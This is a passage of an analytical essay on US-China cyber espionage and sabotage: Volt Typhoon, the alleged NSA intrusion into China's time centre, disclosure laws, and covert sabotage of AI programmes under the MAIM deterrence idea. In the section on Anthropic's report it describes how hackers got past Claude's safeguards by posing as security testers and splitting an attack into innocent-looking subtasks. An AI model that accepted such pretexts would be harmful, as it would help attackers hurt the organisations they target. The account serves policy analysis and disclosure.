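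Volt Typhoon was still active in October 2026. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the telecommunications company Lumen found the group relied more on short-lived chains of hijacked devices after the FBI disrupted its botnet in early 2024. The hackers can build a new chain in under two minutes, and their sessions average about four hours. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, said there is no single network to take down.

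Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected. But Lumen's list also includes universities, government bodies and defence contractors, whose files would be valuable to any spy, so some of Volt Typhoon's access may serve ordinary espionage.

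### The Chinese case on the time centre

In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts Beijing Time, China's standard time. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) describes the three stages the MSS alleged. From March 2022 the NSA allegedly used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from several employees' phones. From April 2023 it allegedly used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers and explore the network. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it allegedly used 42 hacking tools against several internal systems and tried to reach the high-precision ground-based timing system.

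China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published the technical details. It said the hackers got the login for an office computer from one of the phones, which belonged to a network administrator. They connected to that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023. Later they took over a network administrator's computer and from there attacked a firewall and the server that controls who can go online.

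CNCERT blamed the NSA largely because one of the main tools closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. That evidence has the same weakness as CVERC's in the university case, since DanderSpritz was among the programs the Shadow Brokers leaked. CNCERT did publish the addresses of some of the servers that controlled the operation, and outsiders can check those.

The MSS warned that an attack on the timing system could cause communications failures, financial disruption, power cuts, transport paralysis and failed space launches. These systems need accurate clocks. Mobile phone masts, for example, have to coordinate when they transmit, and grid operators compare measurements taken at the same instant in different places. But the MSS was describing a worst case. Losing a backup system might do little harm while the navigation satellites worked, and would matter most in a war, when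 an enemy might be jamming the satellites' signals.

CNCERT's technical report gives the MSS's charge of planned sabotage much less support than expected. It sorts the main tools into three types, for keeping a foothold, building hidden connections and stealing data. It describes the purpose as long-term infiltration and theft, and says only that the hackers attempted to attack the timing system. A later Chinese account, Huanqiu's *先后启用42款特种武器 "北京时间"遭美国网攻更多细节曝光*, describes them as waiting for a chance to get in. On the Chinese evidence, then, the hackers carried out espionage, and the sabotage charge is a guess about their plans. American agencies were also guessing about Volt Typhoon's plans, but they had found the group inside a control system.

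Huanqiu also says that Chinese state security knew about the intrusion from the beginning. If that is true, the MSS watched an American operation against critical infrastructure for about two years and kept quiet for more than a year afterwards, which would be the closest Chinese parallel to Truman's silence about the Soviet pilots. The claim may also be a boast meant to cover an embarrassing failure. CNCERT describes the hackers repeatedly switching off the antivirus software on an administrator's computer, and it would be strange for the MSS to allow that at a national time centre. Even if the MSS was watching, it may have been gathering evidence. Tacit collusion would also require the NSA to understand that Beijing had noticed and was choosing not to object, and nothing suggests that the NSA knew it was being watched.

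### An intruder in a power company

Both cases depend on guesses about the purpose of the access. An engineer at a power company can use one account to check whether a circuit breaker is closed and to open it, and so can anyone who steals the password. Sabotage also usually begins with copying information, since the saboteur needs to know how the equipment works. The hackers themselves may not know what the access is for. They may have orders to maintain it, with their superiors deciding years later whether to use it.

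Suppose a power company that supplies a port and a naval base finds an intruder who has had an administrator's password for three years. Investigators could look for the following signs.

| What investigators check | Would point to spying | Would point to preparing sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Documents copied | Emails, contracts, turbine designs | Diagrams of relays and switchgear, emergency procedures |
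| Activity after the first break-in | Regular copying of new documents | Almost none, except to check or replace passwords |
| Movement through the network | Towards mail and file servers | Towards computers that control substations |
| Software left behind | Programs that find and send files | Programs that open breakers or erase disks |
| Other victims of the same hackers | Ministries, laboratories, arms manufacturers | Water, rail and port companies near military bases |

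The investigators would probably find mixed evidence. Suppose the intruder copied some contracts and the substation diagrams, then logged in every three months and did nothing else. Copying the contracts suggests spying, the repeated logins suggest preparation for sabotage, and the diagrams would be useful for both. Software for opening breakers would be the best evidence of planned sabotage, but its absence would prove little, because an intruder with the right password can open the breakers with the company's own software. Neither CISA nor CNCERT described any destructive software in its case.

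The company would remove the intruder and change its passwords whatever the purpose was, but the government has a harder decision. If it overlooks spying but not preparations for sabotage, a rival preparing sabotage has good reason to copy a few contracts as well, to make the intrusion look like spying. If it treats every intrusion into a power company as preparation for an attack, it may start a crisis over what was only spying.

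### Where the two governments might draw a line

George Perkovich and Lu Chuanying consider the distinction between espionage and more offensive operations especially important for the two governments to discuss. In their conclusion to the joint volume by Levite and colleagues, they judge that operations meant to affect how systems or data perform have "the greatest prospect for triggering unintended escalation". The American and Chinese participants broadly accepted this judgement, although they disagreed about much else. Perkovich and Lu admit in the same chapter that the line between espionage and more offensive operations is badly blurred.

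The chapter also suggests which targets worry Beijing most. Chinese experts wanted Washington to promise not to attack the core apparatus of the state or its military command systems. National timekeeping is close to that category.

The closest thing to an agreed rule is in the United Nations report that Obama and Xi welcomed in 2015. The report, written by a group of experts that included Americans and Chinese, recommends that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, through cyber operations that violate international law. The rule is voluntary, and governments generally treat it as applying in peacetime.

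The rule covers damage and interrupted service but doesn't mention access that an intruder hasn't yet used. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that targeting a service with military uses, as the MSS accused the US of doing, would not necessarily break the UN norms. Volt Typhoon's targets include many civilian services, but the known intrusions haven't cut off anyone's water or electricity. Both governments could therefore prepare sabotage and still claim to respect the rule.

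A stricter agreement would be hard to check. Perkovich and Lu report that China is willing to sign a binding promise that neither country will carry out cyberattacks on the other, but believes Washington would refuse. Even with such a promise, investigators at the power company would still have to work out what the intruder wanted.

### Whether either country has damaged the other

As of early December 2026, the public record appears to contain no cyber operation in which either country destroyed the other's equipment or data, or cut off an essential public service. The two sides' most serious accusations, about Volt Typhoon and the time centre, concern damage that might be done in the future. Ferren and colleagues want Washington to take the Chinese threat more seriously, so they would have had good reason to lead with a case of actual damage if they knew of one, but they lead with dormant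 access.

Some milder disruption has occurred. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* lists three American operations against Chinese hacking networks since 2024: the Raptor Train and QTFY takedowns, and the removal of PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. These operations arguably count as sabotage if the word means deliberately disrupting a system. But Washington announced them openly, and they disabled hackers' tools rather than a Chinese public service. Beijing responded to the QTFY seizure only with words, which suggests that it can tolerate some disruption of its hacking.

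The closest case on the other side is the suspected Chinese break-in that disrupted American farm loan systems, possibly by accident.

In July 2026 at least 12 American states reported attacks by hackers linked to Iran on the industrial controllers that water utilities use (Ferren 2026, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*). Operators in several states reportedly lost control of some functions, and water pressure fell. A similar Chinese attack would probably have become public quickly too, because the operators and their customers would have noticed it. Slow damage is easier to miss. If an intruder made machines wear out early, as Stuxnet did, engineers might blame the manufacturer for years.

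The record gives some support to the idea that the two governments tolerate pre-positioning. Neither Volt Typhoon nor the time centre affair kept the two presidents from meeting or agreeing a trade truce. But "tolerate" may be too strong a word for the American side, because a government that has tried and failed to remove an intruder isn't choosing to put up with it. Ferren and colleagues conclude that American operations have not seriously reduced China's capacity, and Lumen's findings suggest the same about Volt Typhoon. The United States has shown restraint by withholding penalties such as broader sanctions or export controls.

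No publicly known case establishes whether the two governments would show the same restraint after sabotage caused damage. A government that finds an intruder in a power grid can change the passwords before anything happens, and it has no blackout to explain to the public. After an attack, it has to deal with losses and perhaps deaths, and judge whether the attacker will strike again. The absence of known sabotage could mean that each country fears the other's response, or that neither sees much to gain from sabotage before a war. It could also mean that some sabotage has happened and both governments have kept it secret.

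## Whether an attack on an AI programme could stay an open secret

Some American strategists expect AI to give both governments a strong reason for sabotage in peacetime. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A government that had it alone might dominate all the others, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it.

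"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each government avoids a bid for dominance because it expects the other to wreck the attempt. The attacks escalate from covert sabotage, such as a hacker making a training run produce a poor model, to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

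### What the victim has to understand

A threat deters only a government that knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want readiness to attack to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it and knows that the other does too. Governments can establish this in advance and in general terms, without admitting to any attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by saying that its deterrence scheme "doesn't depend on attribution". A government that expects its project to fail has a reason to hold back, whoever makes it fail. This is right about fear before an attack, but it is less clear that attribution doesn't matter afterwards. The same essay recommends gradually stronger attacks to "communicate rising discomfort", and describes early ones as a message that the rival has crossed a line. If Chinese hackers spoil an American training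 run and the engineers blame faulty chips, Washington won't learn that it has crossed Beijing's line. If it suspects Russia, it will wrongly conclude that Moscow is the one objecting. At least for these early attacks, the victim's government needs to know who was responsible and why.

The public doesn't need to know about an attack, and war would probably be less likely if it didn't. An open secret like the one in Korea would suit the theory well, because the victim's leaders would understand the warning without facing demands at home for revenge. Hendrycks and Khoja instead propose that the two governments discuss their limits directly. They also expect opinion to shift until a state can easily justify disrupting a rival's bid for superintelligence, and by then a saboteur might prefer to take credit.

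Critics doubt that the victim could identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, and that a swarm of AI agents might have no clear operator. They also argue that sabotage could be deterred, since an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. These two objections partly weaken each other, because an attacker who is confident of staying hidden has much less to fear from retaliation.

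*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible, and adds that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, so that a government could threaten only missile strikes. Either development would leave less room for an open secret, because the victim wouldn't know whose attack to overlook or because only conspicuous attacks would remain.

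Promising to respond to attacks could also make it harder for Washington to stay silent about them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, calls for credible commitments to answer the theft or sabotage of American AI with measures such as sanctions. Under this proposal, most of the details would be classified, and the public version would be short and deliberately less specific. A vague promise would let a president overlook a small attack without obviously breaking the promise, and would give critics less to quote than a precise one if the attack leaked.

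### What each side has alleged so far

The Chinese accusation closest to this subject concerns a hacking group called NightEagle. QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, presented its research on the group at a conference in Malaysia in July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The group had been breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers since 2023. It was named for how quickly it changed its own servers and for working during the Chinese night. Risky Bulletin adds that its control addresses worked only while an operator was active. The hackers stole emails and also targeted source code repositories and backup storage.

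Feng cites an expert who says the group read important email accounts at one organisation for nearly a year. After Chinese large language models became popular, it allegedly began to target the sectors using them, with a particular interest in AI for China's aerospace industry.

The expert describes stealing intelligence as NightEagle's main objective, and none of these accounts alleges damage. The same access could be used for sabotage, since an attacker could spoil a product by changing its source code and make it harder to repair by destroying the backups. But source code is also worth stealing, and backups hold many files in one place.

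The most detailed American accusation came from a company, Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using the company's model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

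Anthropic had better evidence that AI was involved than the Harbin police offered for their similar claim, because the hackers were using Anthropic's own service. It offered less evidence for the Chinese connection. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose how it had identified the group. The next day Lin Jian, the Chinese spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

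This was also espionage. Anthropic found signs that the hackers passed their access on to other teams, which could have used it for something other than spying, but the company reported no damage. The hackers used Claude as a tool and did not target Anthropic's own AI programme.

In April the White House complained that American AI models were being copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the copiers allegedly hid behind proxy accounts. In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies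 were doing, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them to do it.

In the advisory, the agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the copying less useful. This recommendation comes closer to sabotage than any of the accusations do, because a Chinese developer that trained on the altered answers might end up with a worse model and not know why.

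This may not count as sabotage, because the Chinese company would be taking the bad answers itself, against the seller's terms. It is also hardly secret, since the agencies published the advice. The advisory also describes Chinese companies checking the quality of what they receive to detect such countermeasures. But if one of them did lose months of work this way, complaining would be awkward.

Beijing did not publicly treat the advice as a threat. According to an Associated Press report in La Nación (2026), the foreign ministry rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet that month.

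The specific allegations about AI concern copying, and so does most of the American case about QTFY's alleged break-ins at Energy Department laboratories. If either government has found that the other damaged an AI project, it has not said so publicly.

### Companies as victims

Private companies own most of the likely American targets, so a victim could name a suspect without asking the government. Anthropic named a suspect about two months after it detected a hacking campaign. It had told the authorities during its investigation, so officials had time to ask it to stay silent, though it isn't publicly known whether any did.

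A company may be less eager to publish when it is the victim. Anthropic could present itself as the firm that caught and stopped the hackers. But a developer that announces sabotage of its own model invites customers to ask whether the model they use is safe, and investors to ask how the intruder got in. It might also fear that revealing a delay to its next product would help a competitor.

Chinese developers probably have less freedom to go public, because they depend on the state's goodwill.

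### What companies have to disclose

Laws may force a company to report an attack it would rather keep quiet, but they require only limited disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its rule on hacking in 2023. Once a listed company decides an incident is material, meaning important to investors, it has four business days to disclose it. The notice must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it doesn't have to name the attacker.

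A company can delay the notice by up to 30 days if the attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay by another 30 days, and then by a further 60 in extraordinary national-security cases. After 120 days, only the SEC can grant more time. The rule covers only companies that file reports with the SEC, so it may apply to the owner of a data centre but not to the developer who rents it.

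California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers large developers whether or not they are publicly traded. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so developers would not normally have to report sabotage that only made a model worse. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries.

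China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other companies have four. The reports go to the authorities and include any clues about the attacker, but the measures don't require a public announcement. They therefore help Beijing learn of an attack early and let it decide what to make public.

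None of these rules requires a company to accuse a foreign state. They can make an incident public, or at least known to officials, and leave governments, investigators and the press to work out who did it. How much the disclosure matters depends on the kind of attack.

### A training run that goes quietly wrong

In the first hypothetical case, a Chinese intruder changes a few lines of the software that an American company uses to train a new model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights over weeks or months. The change makes a small share of the adjustments slightly wrong, so the finished model performs worse than expected and the company loses half a year.

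At first, only the attacker would know that an attack had happened. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the unpredictability of training helps attackers hide, and hardware also fails often without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model, and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is more optimistic about detection. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track a model's performance so closely that they might well notice interference before training ends, and could then return to an earlier saved copy. But engineers who notice a problem don't necessarily suspect an intruder, and may restore the copy, replace some machines and carry on.

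If the company found the altered code, perhaps a few dozen people would know, including executives, outside investigators and FBI agents. Any of them could talk. A listed company might have to disclose the incident if the loss was large enough, but California's law would probably not apply. The company would have good reasons to say as little as possible.

The view that public accusation rules out tolerated sabotage is weakest for an attack on an AI programme, because so few people have the evidence and most of them work for the victim. Even a leak might not force the president to act. The public would see little proof, and in Bloch and McManus's experiments a denial lowered support for escalation most when proof was scarce. A private complaint of the kind Perkovich and Lu propose would also be possible, though it wouldn't recover the half-year the company had lost.

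Both governments could therefore plausibly stay silent about an attack, but Washington may not know that one has happened. If the company never finds the code, the US government cannot choose to tolerate it. Beijing could privately hint at the sabotage, but that would risk another leak like the one after Geneva.

Tabletop exercises provide some evidence that rivals might tolerate this sort of attack. MIRI reports that players representing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly, and the situation was stable. MIRI warns that the sample is limited. Such losses are also easier to accept in an exercise than in a real company, which has to explain them to shareholders.

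The attacker also has difficulty finding out whether the sabotage worked. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress in AI. An attacker that sees no effect may try a bigger attack, which would be harder to hide.

### A data centre that loses power

In the second case, malicious code opens the circuit breakers at a large data centre in Texas and keeps the backup generators from starting. The intruder might have gained access years earlier, as in the pre-positioning that American agencies attribute to Volt Typhoon. One company has its models trained at the site, and many others rent computers there.

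Customers would notice the outage within minutes, so nobody could keep it secret. Establishing the cause would take longer. The owner, the power company and the equipment's manufacturer would each have some of the evidence, and whichever security firm they hired would soon have a copy of the code. Code written to open breakers and block generators would leave little doubt that the outage was deliberate, but tracing it to the Chinese state could take months.

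The attorney general could delay a listed owner's notice to investors for up to 120 days. But the delay wouldn't apply to the security firm, or to a foreign company that found the same code elsewhere, and reporters would already be asking why the power had failed. Officials could reply that the investigation was continuing, which would probably be true for a while. That would be a believable reason for silence about the attacker for weeks or months, but much less believable after that.

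Washington's response is less certain. Under Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory of "agreed competition", both sides could tolerate the attack because it did much less harm than an armed attack. But Leal and Musgrave found that Americans accept stronger retaliation as economic damage grows. Once the FBI had named China, the attack would no longer be an open secret, and doing nothing would be hard to defend. A president might still be able to justify a limited response, such as sanctions or a small cyberattack.

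If American hackers caused an outage at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, Chinese officials would hear about it within hours. They could blame an equipment fault, and few outsiders could disprove that.

As a deterrent, this kind of attack has an advantage over a spoiled training run because the victim is much more likely to realise that it was an attack. MIRI doubts that it would achieve much else. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and an AI developer can move its work to other sites. To delay a project for long, the attacker might have to hit several data centres, which more people would notice.

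### A strike that everyone can see

The third case has a recent precedent. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting many of Amazon's services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

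Amazon was cautious for about a day, first saying that "objects" had hit one of the buildings and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. By late Monday it had confirmed that drones struck two of the sites directly and landed near the third, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran then confirmed that it had targeted the sites.

The two countries were already at war, so the episode is weak evidence about restraint in peacetime, but it gives an idea of how fast the facts come out. After a missile strike on an American data centre, staff, neighbours and customers would know at once, and anyone with a phone could publish what they saw. Radar or satellites would probably show where the missile came from. Silence would not be credible, and a denial would not help much against evidence that strong. Even scholars who think governments can tolerate denials that nobody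 believes would struggle to fit a missile attack on American soil into their theory.

The best counterexample is Israel's bombing of the suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel did not officially admit it for more than ten years, and Syria did not strike back. But the building stood in a desert, had no customers, and was a secret whose purpose the Syrian government didn't want to explain, none of which is true of a commercial data centre.

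Physical sabotage can be less obvious than a missile strike, though. An agent who started a fire among a data centre's backup batteries could do a lot of damage that looked like an accident. Everyone would know about the fire, but investigators might need months to discover that it was arson, and longer to find out who was behind it. The two governments could keep quiet about the sabotage almost as easily as about the spoiled training run.
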